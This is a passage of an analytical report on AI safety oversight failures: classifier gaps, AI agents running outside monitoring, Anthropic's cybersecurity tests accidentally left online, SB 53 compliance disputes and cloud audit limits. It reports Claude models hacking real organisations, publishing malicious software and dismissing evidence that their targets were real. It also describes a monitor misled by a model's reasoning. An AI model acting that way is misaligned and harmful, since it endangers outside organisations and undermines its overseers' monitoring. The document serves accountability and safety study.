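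The gap in the filters' coverage may have lasted so long partly because conversations between contractors and an unfiltered model had no obvious side effect. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes two other failures that staff eventually noticed through their side effects. A filter meant to keep certain transcripts out of Claude's training data had failed for several generations of models, and Anthropic discovered this only while investigating a recent model's behaviour. In another case, AI agents ran outside the company's monitoring on machines with very sensitive resources, and staff found out because one of the agents deleted a large number of jobs.

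Anthropic deserves credit for publishing all this, and thezvi thinks Anthropic's main worry is the right one. If somebody claimed to have beaten the classifiers, thezvi would think there was a good chance they had avoided them rather than found a jailbreak. Anthropic's argument in 2025 focused on jailbreaks.

This part of the report has had little outside review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee Anthropic, has been able to request an external review of these reports since April 2026, but it did not request one for the August edition. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, covers a different section and is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The review written by Claude in the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026)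 also belongs to the misalignment section. The Next Web and the bloggers agree because they all read the same document. The figures for the contractors' route and the result of the search therefore depend on Anthropic's own account.

### The arithmetic of layers with an exception

Suppose that a model's training lets through 5% of harmful requests, a classifier misses 10% of those, and later monitoring misses 20% of what remains. Of 100,000 harmful requests, 5,000 get past the training, 500 also get past the classifier, and 100 get past all three layers. Together the layers miss 0.1% of harmful requests (0.05 × 0.10 × 0.20).

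Now suppose that a share *e* of the harmful requests takes a route that bypasses all three. Every one of those gets through, and the layers miss 0.1% of the others. The total share missed is

*e* + (1 − *e*) × 0.001.

If *e* is 1%, then 1,000 of the 100,000 requests bypass the layers, and 99 of the remaining 99,000 get through them. The total is 1,099, or roughly 1.1%, about eleven times as many as without the exception.

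| Layers | Share that bypasses them | Total missed |
|---|---|---|
| As above | None | 0.1% |
| As above | 1% | 1.1% |
| Each ten times better | 1% | 1.0% |
| As above | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Making each layer ten times better cuts the number of requests they miss from 99 to about a tenth of one, but the other 1,000 still bypass them. No improvement to the layers can bring the total below *e*. A company would gain far more by finding and closing the bypass than by improving its classifier. Even an exception of 0.1%, the same as the layers' combined miss rate, doubles the total.

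Anthropic's contractors may not have bypassed every safeguard, since Claude's training to refuse probably still worked. If the exception applies to a share *e* of traffic, and a layer that still covers that traffic misses a share *s*, the total share missed is *e* × *s* + (1 − *e*) × 0.001. With *e* at 1% and *s* at 5%, that is about 0.15%, only 1.5 times the 0.1% missed with no exception.

This calculation is the more favourable one for Anthropic, and it holds for someone who simply asks and accepts a refusal. But in 2025 Anthropic wrote that widely known jailbreaks could get around the refusals of most AI models, and it relied on its classifiers to make such jailbreaks rare. For an attacker who looked up a known jailbreak, *s* would be close to 1, and the total would again be close to 1.1%.

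### Why the share must be of harmful requests

An exception for 1% of all traffic gives an *e* of 1% only if harmful requests are equally common on every route, as was assumed in the example of Larkspur, the invented company.

If harmful requests are instead ten times as common on the unfiltered route, that route carries about 9.2% of all harmful requests, and the total missed is about 9.3%. If they are a tenth as common there, it carries only about 0.1%, and the total missed is 0.2%. The total missed therefore differs by a factor of more than forty between the two cases, although the unfiltered route carries 1% of traffic in both.

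It isn't obvious which case is closer to that of Anthropic's contractors. Most were doing paid tasks for an employer that knew who they were, which would discourage misuse. But an attacker may have found it easier to get a job with a vendor than to spend 50 hours on a jailbreak.

The 1,197 flagged transcripts are not enough to estimate *e* either. At least 1,135 came from Anthropic's staff or from red-teaming, so nearly all of them were probably written without harmful intent, even though their wording was harmful. For a risk estimate, *e* should count requests from people who would use the answers to do harm. Estimating it would require knowing how many such people used each route, which Anthropic has not published.

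### How one switch disables several layers

Multiplying the miss rates assumes that the layers fail independently. Attackers already make that doubtful, because Anthropic's classifiers are language models, like Claude, and wording that deceives Claude may also deceive the classifiers.

A shared switch is a more serious problem. Suppose a classifier and a monitoring system are each off for 1% of requests. If the outages are independent, both are off for 0.01% of requests. If one switch controls both, they are off together for 1% of requests, a hundred times as often. A list of safeguards does not show whether they share a switch.

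Layers can also depend on each other without having a switch in common. In its October 2024 plan, Anthropic suggested having a simple model scan the traffic and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. This saves money, but the stronger model never receives requests that the simple one fails to flag. If the simple model stops running, the stronger one receives no requests and raises no alarm.

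To prevent this, *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* recommends that logging continue whenever a switch turns off blocking, and that companies regularly send prompts that a working filter must catch. The number of prompts needed to detect a gap depends on how much of the traffic it affects.

Anthropic's contracted red-teamers were already writing dangerous prompts on the platforms as part of their job, so working classifiers should have flagged prompts regularly. A weekly count of flags for every platform, including those with none, would have shown zero flags where the red-teamers worked.

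## Anthropic's offline tests that were connected to the internet

Anthropic's contractors used models without working filters because nobody had noticed what one setting did on their platforms. In its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic turned the filters off on purpose and relied on test networks with no internet connection to keep the models away from real systems. Some of the networks were connected to the internet, and Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations.

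### Why companies test models without safeguards

A developer needs to know how well a new model can hack before deciding which safeguards to release it with. A common test is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a machine on an invented company's network and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes running such tests without cybersecurity safeguards as standard practice. When Anthropic later ran its classifiers on transcripts of these exercises, the classifiers triggered near the start, probably because the model is instructed to carry out an attack. Having the classifiers on during the test would have mostly measured the classifiers instead of the model's hacking ability.

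Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that this kind of testing is safe only if the test environment is properly contained. The models still had their safety training and ran on machines with no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems or customer data. But that training offers limited protection when the test instructs a model to attack, so the safety of everyone outside Anthropic depended mostly on the network being closed.

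### Six runs out of 141,006

Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests, had left internet access open. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which it thought Claude could have got online and found six in which a model had broken into real systems. Four of the six affected the same organisation, so Anthropic counted three incidents, one per organisation.

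The models used basic techniques to get in, and in the most serious case they reached a database of live data. One model also published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside machines.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An incident that Anthropic's first review missed |
| April | The earliest incident that the first review found |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
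| July 23 | Anthropic starts its review and stops all cybersecurity tests |
| July 24 | Anthropic identifies three incidents |
| July 27 | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the three organisations |
| July 30 | Anthropic publishes its account |
| August | Anthropic finds the January incident |
| September 9 | Anthropic discloses the January incident |

Anthropic found the first three incidents within a day of starting to look. The earliest of those three had gone unnoticed for at least about three months, and the January incident for at least six.

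### What each company believed

Anthropic believed that the tests were offline, but it is less clear whether Irregular did. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding, which suggests that the two companies had different ideas about how the tests should run. However, Anthropic also writes that neither company knew about the misconfiguration, which suggests that Irregular thought the network was closed too.

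Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes the internet access as unintentional but argues that some tests need controlled access because real attackers use the internet. A firm that runs some tests online and others offline needs to agree with the customer on a record of which tests have internet access. Irregular now plans to document each exercise's set-up and assumptions with its customers, so such records were probably missing or unclear before.

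The companies also describe the instructions differently. Irregular says it gave the models the target's internal addresses. Anthropic says none of its prompts specified which systems were in scope. Both accounts can be right, since giving a model some addresses doesn't forbid it from trying others.

Before the tests began, either company could have checked whether the exercise was connected to the internet by trying to contact an outside website from every machine in it, using every set of credentials available there. Checking only the machine where the model started might have missed the connection, because Claude Mythos 5 got online with credentials it found during the exercise. Anthropic lists checking all internet access paths among the precautions that could have prevented the incidents.

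Irregular normally checks that the name of an invented company doesn't match a real one, but in one exercise it missed a little-known website with the same name. A better search might have spared the website's owner, but the match would have been harmless if the network had been closed.

The statement in the prompt did not close the network. Irregular built the environment and was responsible for closing its network. Anthropic had removed the other safeguards, so it was responsible for confirming that the network was closed before relying on that.

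### Why nobody noticed

Irregular typically has two or three days to run thousands of simulations. It reports that the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic's review found six such runs, a rate of about one in 23,500. Monitoring software that looks for attacks is little help because the models are supposed to attack something, so the software also flags their legitimate actions.

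This explains why people looking through transcripts for bad behaviour could have missed the incidents, but not why nobody noticed traffic leaving the network. If a test should be offline, any connection to an outside address is a fault, whatever the model is doing. The runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so an alarm on outgoing traffic could have given staff time to stop them. Anthropic concedes that both companies could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that real-time monitoring would have helped.

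An AI reviewer could also have missed the worst case. When Anthropic later ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%.

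By July 30 Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion. Irregular says the website with the matching name lacked several common security protections, which may help explain why its owner noticed nothing. The public software library that hosted the malicious package automatically removed it within about an hour, but there is no sign that the removal led anyone to Anthropic.

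### Irregular's other customers

OpenAI's models had reached Hugging Face through a software flaw, not an open setting. But OpenAI also used Irregular, and it later admitted, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026), that a misconfigured test had let a model attack a real website with the same name as the invented target. Irregular says that models from a few of its customers were involved in the incident with the matching name. Competing companies' models may therefore have attacked the same small website because the companies had hired the same tester.

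Meta confirmed a similar incident in early August. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, records that a Meta model got into another company's system but did no damage. The entry's AI-generated summary attributes the breach to "a misconfigured AI model". However, Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that the developers pointed to a misconfiguration involving Irregular, so anyone relying on the summary would look for the fault at Meta instead of Irregular.

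In The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, a spokesperson for Irregular calls the Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". The spokesperson would not say whether other clients had been affected. None of the four companies answered The Record's questions about possible legal action or contact with the police.

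In its post, Irregular traces the issue to a single test scenario, but Anthropic says its three incidents each involved a different scenario. One network setting might have affected several scenarios, or Irregular might have been writing mainly about the website with the matching name. The discrepancy matters because Irregular responded by disabling "the affected evaluation", which would be enough only if the fault was confined to that evaluation. Irregular says it has since fixed the problems, though CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* notes that the company gave few details.

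### The fourth incident

In August, while gathering transcripts for an outside investigation by METR, Anthropic found more tests that had been connected to the internet. The January incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, happened in one of them.

The first review relied on an AI agent's search, which missed this set of transcripts. The review's count of 141,006 runs included only those Anthropic believed could have reached the internet, so the review looked more complete than it was. Anthropic had already been wrong about which tests were online. Even a perfect reading of every transcript in the review would not have revealed the January incident, because its transcripts were not included. Anthropic discovered the omission while preparing for METR's investigation, before METR had reported anything.

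Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside its cybersecurity tests. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts this scan selected. Anthropic found the same four incidents and no others of "similar or worse severity", so there may have been milder incidents.

The new search found all four known incidents, which is modest evidence that it works. A search that detects only half of such incidents would find all four about one time in 16. But Anthropic already knew about the four when it designed the search, so this was an easier test than finding unknown incidents. The result is also little evidence that the search can detect incidents that leave no obvious trace in a transcript.

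The January incident involved a second misconfiguration, this time in Anthropic's own test software. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* that the model accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that the task was impossible and tried to abort it. Anthropic had provided a command for this, but the misconfiguration made it fail. The model tried to give up seven more times, then went on to break into an outsider's machine. The run ended only when the model had used up its allowance of text.

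### Was it mainly an operational failure?

In July Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which models don't behave as their developers intend. It had told the models to attack and said they had no internet access, so they had some reason to treat everything they found as part of the exercise. They reached the internet through an open connection rather than by breaking out. The most recent of the three models, an internal research model, also stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

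But the same disclosure contained strong evidence against this view. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real company, but never stopped because of this. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing its package on the real internet would be a real attack, then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated.

On August 31 Anthropic described the incidents as a security failure combined with two alignment problems. By September it regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had said. It now thought the models had been biased in interpreting the evidence and reckless in pursuing the task.

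Part of its case rests on experiments with Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic also reran the model from partway through the transcript, with stronger signs that the systems were real. When it was about to commit to publishing the package, the share of reruns in which it admitted that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it continued about as often as before. It abandoned the original route only when Anthropic inserted an unambiguous statement that it was dealing with the public internet.

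The research model's decision to stop is also less reassuring because the model continued the attack in most cases when Anthropic reran parts of that incident.

Anthropic still believes that closed networks would have prevented all four incidents, and this is almost certainly right. The open connection is therefore the first thing to fix, but it doesn't excuse the models' behavior. Their training was the main protection left if isolation failed. The two protections were not independent, because the false statement in the prompt weakened the second by giving the models a reason to dismiss signs that their targets were real.

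In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions against real targets. This suggests that misconfigured networks only partly explain such behaviour.

Newer models seem to behave better, but not well enough to run without isolation. In a simulated version of the capture-the-flag problem, Claude Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were correct, so the result doesn't show how often they would mistake the real internet for a simulation.

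### METR's investigation

Anthropic announced in September that it had signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents independently. The agreement runs for eight weeks at first and can be extended if both sides agree. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic employees may share confidential information with it. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it considers necessary.

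If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement, they ended in early November. METR does not appear to have published any findings by early December.

After OpenAI's disclosure, METR had already proposed independent investigations of serious incidents. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, a central question would be which "motives" drove the AI agents. Such an investigation could test Anthropic's revised explanation of the models' behaviour, but it might reveal less about how Anthropic and Irregular came to misunderstand each other.

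METR's access also doesn't guarantee that the public will see the evidence. In a separate project, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, although METR could disclose the removals and still share its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic's summary of the terms for the incident investigation covers access and duration but not who may redact the findings.

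## OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and California's law on safety commitments

Outsiders learned what went wrong in Anthropic's tests mainly because Anthropic chose to tell them. California has tried to make developers' safety claims enforceable through its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Since January 2026, the law has required the largest AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which is a written policy on which dangers a company tests its models for and which safeguards it then applies.

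In February 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking this law with GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. The dispute was over whether a condition in one column of a table also applied to the column beside it.

### One table and two readings

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model is High in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a safety report published on February 5. The company wasn't certain that the model had reached this level but couldn't rule it out.

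For such a model, the framework's safeguards column requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" when OpenAI uses the model internally on a large scale. These safeguards address the risk that the model could deceive its developers or sabotage their work. The risk column describes a model that gets around OpenAI's monitoring, but only "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

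| | Critics' reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the safeguards | High cyber capability and large-scale internal use | The same, plus long-range autonomy |
| Did GPT-5.3-Codex trigger them? | Yes | No, because OpenAI found no such autonomy |
| Did OpenAI keep to its framework? | No | Yes |

OpenAI was already monitoring the model's internal use, but only after the model had acted. It conceded in the system card that this monitoring would not be enough for the formal safeguards report the framework calls for. On the critics' reading, OpenAI had come close to admitting the breach.

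The wording favours the critics. The safeguards column already contains one condition, large-scale internal use, so OpenAI could easily have added autonomy as another. The framework also lists a lack of autonomy as one argument OpenAI can make that its misalignment safeguards are sufficient. A model without autonomy would therefore still need the report, though the report might be easy to write.

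OpenAI's reading makes more sense in light of the framework's purpose. The framework is supposed to match safeguards to risks, and the only risk in that row that comes from the model itself depends on autonomy.

### Did the model have long-range autonomy?

OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous and that it had always meant the safeguards to apply only when High cyber capability came with long-range autonomy. It promised to make this explicit in a later version. A spokesperson told Fortune that the model had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests and that internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

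*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) includes critics' responses to OpenAI. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project said OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. It also said OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks alone.

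The evidence in the system card is mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 80% of OpenAI's simulated network attacks, compared with about 53% for its predecessor, and OpenAI itself took this as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make new findings after tens of hours of work. But the model solved none of the challenges in a test by Irregular that required planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

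OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy. It assumed that the model lacked this autonomy because it had no evidence of it, even though it had assumed that the model was High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that out. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cybersecurity, it would have needed the safeguards even under its own reading.

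### The outcome so far

The California attorney general's office, which enforces SB 53, told Fortune in February that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have become public by early December, though a private inquiry remains possible.

Another legal question is which document bound OpenAI in February. Fortune's coverage at the time treated the Preparedness Framework as binding under SB 53. In May, OpenAI published a separate document for legal compliance, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and by July *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models…* (Nolan, 2026) described the Preparedness Framework as voluntary.

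That July article followed OpenAI's disclosure that its models had broken into Hugging Face, reportedly working on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the model responsible "clearly has long-range autonomy" and asked where the safeguards were. That model was newer, so the incident doesn't show what GPT-5.3-Codex could do. But it weakened OpenAI's defence for later models, because the condition OpenAI said was missing in February now seemed to be present.

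In September the Midas Project alleged at least three more violations. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the May framework commits OpenAI to assigning each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. OpenAI's published reports on GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contain no tiers. The company had instead assessed both models under the Preparedness Framework, which has no loss-of-control category. OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied.

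This complaint is easier to check than the first, because anyone can look for a tier in a published report. If the report doesn't list one, OpenAI may still have assigned a tier internally.

### What SB 53 lets the state check

SB 53 largely lets developers decide what their frameworks contain, but forbids them to break those frameworks or make misleading statements about their compliance. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and send it summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law protects employees who report dangers, and employees may be the most likely to know that a safeguard isn't running.

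Accounts of the law differ on how much it lets the state verify. Ziosi (2026), in the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, describes an approach that trusts companies to manage risks but empowers government bodies to verify their claims. Gallagher, in the Midas Project article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, finds no mechanism for independently verifying that a company followed its framework. Gallagher is more accurate about routine checks. SB 53 creates no inspectors and requires no audits, so the state mostly compares documents unless the attorney general opens an investigation or sues. The attorney general can then demand records.

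In the GPT-5.3-Codex case, comparing documents was nearly enough to find the gap, because OpenAI had written that its monitoring did not meet the standard for a formal report. If OpenAI had wrongly written that its monitoring met the standard, the documents would have matched, and the state would have needed the company's internal records.

The law is also narrow in scope. It concerns catastrophic risks, which it defines as those involving more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the break-in it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

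New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California usually allows 15 days. The act also sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Hochul announced that this office would assess large developers and publish annual reports, but she didn't mention a right to inspect their systems.

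The European Union's AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission demand documents and any other information it needs to judge whether the provider of a general-purpose model is complying. If that isn't enough, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the model through its API or to its source code.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
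|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Due to take effect January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025, Commission's enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
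| Access to the model | No inspection power | None announced | Commission can evaluate it |

For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum European fine would be $600 million. The power to evaluate a model is less useful for a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, because questioning the model would show what it can do, but not whether OpenAI was monitoring its own staff's use of it. The Commission would have to demand logs or order technical checks of the monitoring to establish that.

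### Deceptive claims and the advantage of being vague

A US company can also break the law by making a false safety claim that no statute required it to make. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans deceptive business practices, and states have similar laws. The FTC considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

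The FTC alleged in 2020 that Zoom had promised end-to-end encryption, which allows only the participants to decrypt a call, while holding keys that could decrypt its customers' meetings. Zoom settled without admitting fault. The promise had a definite technical meaning, so investigators could compare it with how the system worked.

States have begun to question AI companies' claims too. In an August 2026 letter published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), several state attorneys general faulted OpenAI for failing to confirm that its supposedly isolated test environment was isolated. Florida had already sued OpenAI in June. On the first page of the *Complaint* (2026), the Florida Attorney General cites OpenAI's web page on parental controls and retorts, "Not so."

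These laws punish specific promises more readily than vague ones. The invented company Larkspur promised to filter all its traffic but left 2% unfiltered. If it had promised "appropriate safeguards" instead, it could have filtered half as much traffic and been harder to sue.

Gallagher argues that SB 53 has already had this effect. Just before the law came into force, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework that was much thinner than its voluntary policy and attached no binding safeguards to its risk tiers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project accused the company of breaking, may not be much firmer. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) argue in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* that it guarantees no particular protection.

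Precise promises are easier for outsiders to check. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. Anyone could see that this was over the limit, though the company replied that the rule didn't apply to a coding model.

Precise commitments can also distort a company's judgement. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's earlier policy, said its thresholds created "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked dangerous capabilities, although he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. OpenAI faced a similar incentive in February, when a finding of long-range autonomy would have required safeguards the company didn't have.

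There is a reasonable case for keeping the law flexible. Gallagher cites the policy analyst Dean Ball, who considers SB 53's lack of detailed rules a possible strength because the technology changes too fast for legislators to set good standards. Gallagher would prefer an independent body to write the standards under government supervision, as happens with US accounting rules. Companies would then gain less from being vague, because they could no longer escape a requirement by leaving it out of their own frameworks.

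### How firm are companies' commitments?

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, tried to measure how much these documents commit companies to. The study, by the non-profit SaferAI, scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0%, for not mentioning the subject, to 100%, for exemplary treatment. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". The researchers weighted the scores by each criterion's importance and combined them.

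Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33%. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored highest on deployment measures, the safeguards against misuse of a released model, with 40% each. OpenAI lost marks because it listed "potential safeguards" without committing to them. No company set a firm numerical standard for these safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks.

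Commitments to outside verification were weaker still. Only OpenAI and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, described a process for outsiders to verify that their deployment measures were sufficient. Both left its use to their own discretion, and each scored 25%. The study discloses that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework.

Stelling and colleagues scored only the written frameworks, so a company with strong practices and a vague document could score lower than one with weak practices and a detailed document. A score of 40% therefore doesn't mean that a company has 40% of the safeguards it needs. They also deliberately chose a demanding standard, and other researchers might grade the same passage differently. The scores are better evidence of what an outsider could hold a company to. A company that adopted the best commitment from any of the 12 frameworks on every criterion would still have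 scored only 54%.

### What OpenAI's 0.1% leaves out

OpenAI has made a much more precise claim about its monitoring. AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports that less than 0.1% of the traffic from OpenAI's internal coding agents went unmonitored in 2026, and that the system had reviewed tens of millions of agent sessions over about five months. If the total was 20 million, up to 20,000 sessions could have gone unreviewed.

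Those sessions came mostly from custom or local set-ups, where an agent might behave differently or have different access, so they weren't a random sample. OpenAI also said it couldn't yet confidently estimate how often the monitor missed misbehaviour in the sessions it did review.

The choice of denominator matters even more, as it did for Larkspur's dashboard, which counted only requests that reached the gateway. OpenAI's figure covers coding agents that its employees use, but the company also runs models during training and testing. If training and testing produced as many sessions as the coding agents and none of those sessions were monitored, OpenAI would be monitoring 99.9% of the coding agents' sessions but just under 50% of the total.

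METR reported in October 2026 that when its testing began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models practise tasks and learn from their scores. This doesn't contradict the 0.1% figure, because that figure was calculated without those runs.

OpenAI says it has since expanded its monitoring of models that use tools during training and testing. In *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published in October, it said it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The new claim is much broader, but it doesn't cover runs of weaker models, and OpenAI decides which models count as weaker.

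## What cloud audits certify: the Pentagon's Microsoft cloud and SOC 2 reports

California's law on AI safety commitments requires no routine audits, but cloud companies that sell to the US government or to large businesses go through them regularly. These audits cover general security, such as who can access customers' data. AI companies also buy them, and a customer who asks whether an AI service is safe may receive an audit report. In both government and private audits, the auditor starts from the provider's own description of its system. If the provider describes something vaguely or leaves it out, the auditor may never examine it.

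### The digital escorts

In July 2025 ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, reported that Microsoft had for nearly a decade used engineers in China to help maintain the US Defense Department's cloud systems. These systems held sensitive data ranked just below classified, including material that directly supported military operations. The department required anyone working with such data to be a citizen, national or permanent resident of the US.

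Microsoft's workaround was the "digital escort", an American with a security clearance who entered commands on a foreign engineer's behalf. A typical job went like this:

1. An engineer in China filed a ticket to take on a piece of maintenance.
2. An escort in the United States picked up the ticket and met the engineer on a video call.
3. The engineer briefly described the job, such as updating a firewall, and sent the commands.
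4. The escort pasted the commands into the government's cloud.

The engineer never touched the system directly, but this protected the government only if the escort could recognise a harmful command, and many escorts couldn't. One contractor, Insight Global, advertised an escort job paying from $18 an hour that required a clearance but listed technical skills only as preferred. The company's team of about 50 handled hundreds of interactions a month with Microsoft's staff in China, and one member told ProPublica that "we really can't tell" whether the engineers' work was malicious. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, agreed that an escort would have no idea if a script called "fix_servers.sh" did something else, but he thought the engineers could disrupt only a limited range of systems.

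The escort idea came from ordinary building security. US government guidelines for on-site maintenance already recommended escorting uncleared workers, but with escorts who were technically qualified as well as cleared. ProPublica did not report any attack through the escort system, and acknowledged that it would be hard to know whether one had happened.

### What Microsoft told the government

Since 2011 the US government has vetted cloud services through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). A provider writes a system security plan describing its protections and hires an outside assessor to check them. Officials then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Defense Department adds its own requirements, including the one on citizenship.

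ProPublica obtained the 125-page plan that Microsoft submitted to the department in February 2025. About two-thirds of the way through, under the heading "Escorted Access", Microsoft wrote that a screened operator would escort "non-screened personnel" whenever they asked for access to its government cloud. Microsoft did not mention China or foreign engineers anywhere in the plan, or that the escorts could be contractors from a staffing agency.

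Microsoft's sentence was true, but it didn't identify the unscreened people or prompt a reviewer to ask who they were. A reviewer could easily have pictured new employees in Seattle waiting for their background checks instead of engineers in China. The two groups pose very different risks, because Chinese law gives officials broad powers to collect data, and experts told ProPublica that a Chinese citizen would find it hard to refuse them.

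Microsoft maintained that it had disclosed the arrangement and that the government had approved it. This is true in the narrow sense that officials at the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the department's IT, reviewed and accepted a plan that mentioned escorts. John Sherman, a former chief information officer of the department, said he had not known about the escorts and described the problem as a failure to ask the vendor "the perfect question". It would probably have been enough to ask who the unscreened people were, where they worked, and whether the escorts understood what they were typing.

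In 2024 Tom Schiller, a former Insight Global contractor, complained to a Defense Department hotline and to members of Congress. DISA's inspector general interviewed him under oath, closed the case that August and passed the information to the agency's management. About a year later, a DISA spokesperson told ProPublica that "literally no one seems to know anything about this".

The outside assessor, Kratos, did not resolve the matter either. Microsoft paid Kratos for the assessment and says it demonstrated the escort process to Kratos but not directly to federal officials. Kratos told ProPublica that it determines whether providers document their controls accurately. It would not say whether Microsoft had done so in this plan, or whether its assessors knew that unscreened staff could include foreigners. A former official at the agency that houses FedRAMP compared the payment arrangement to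 a restaurant hiring its own health inspector. Kratos denied that clients could buy a result and pointed to its independent accreditation. But escorts did accompany unscreened staff, so even an assessor with no financial interest could have missed the problem by checking only for that.

In its defence, Microsoft said that foreign staff had no direct access to customers' systems or data, that escorts received training, that a US employee reviewed requests, and that automated reviews looked for dangerous code. Some of these safeguards may have worked well, but Microsoft would not give details of the request review, so outsiders can't judge how much it made up for escorts who couldn't understand the commands.

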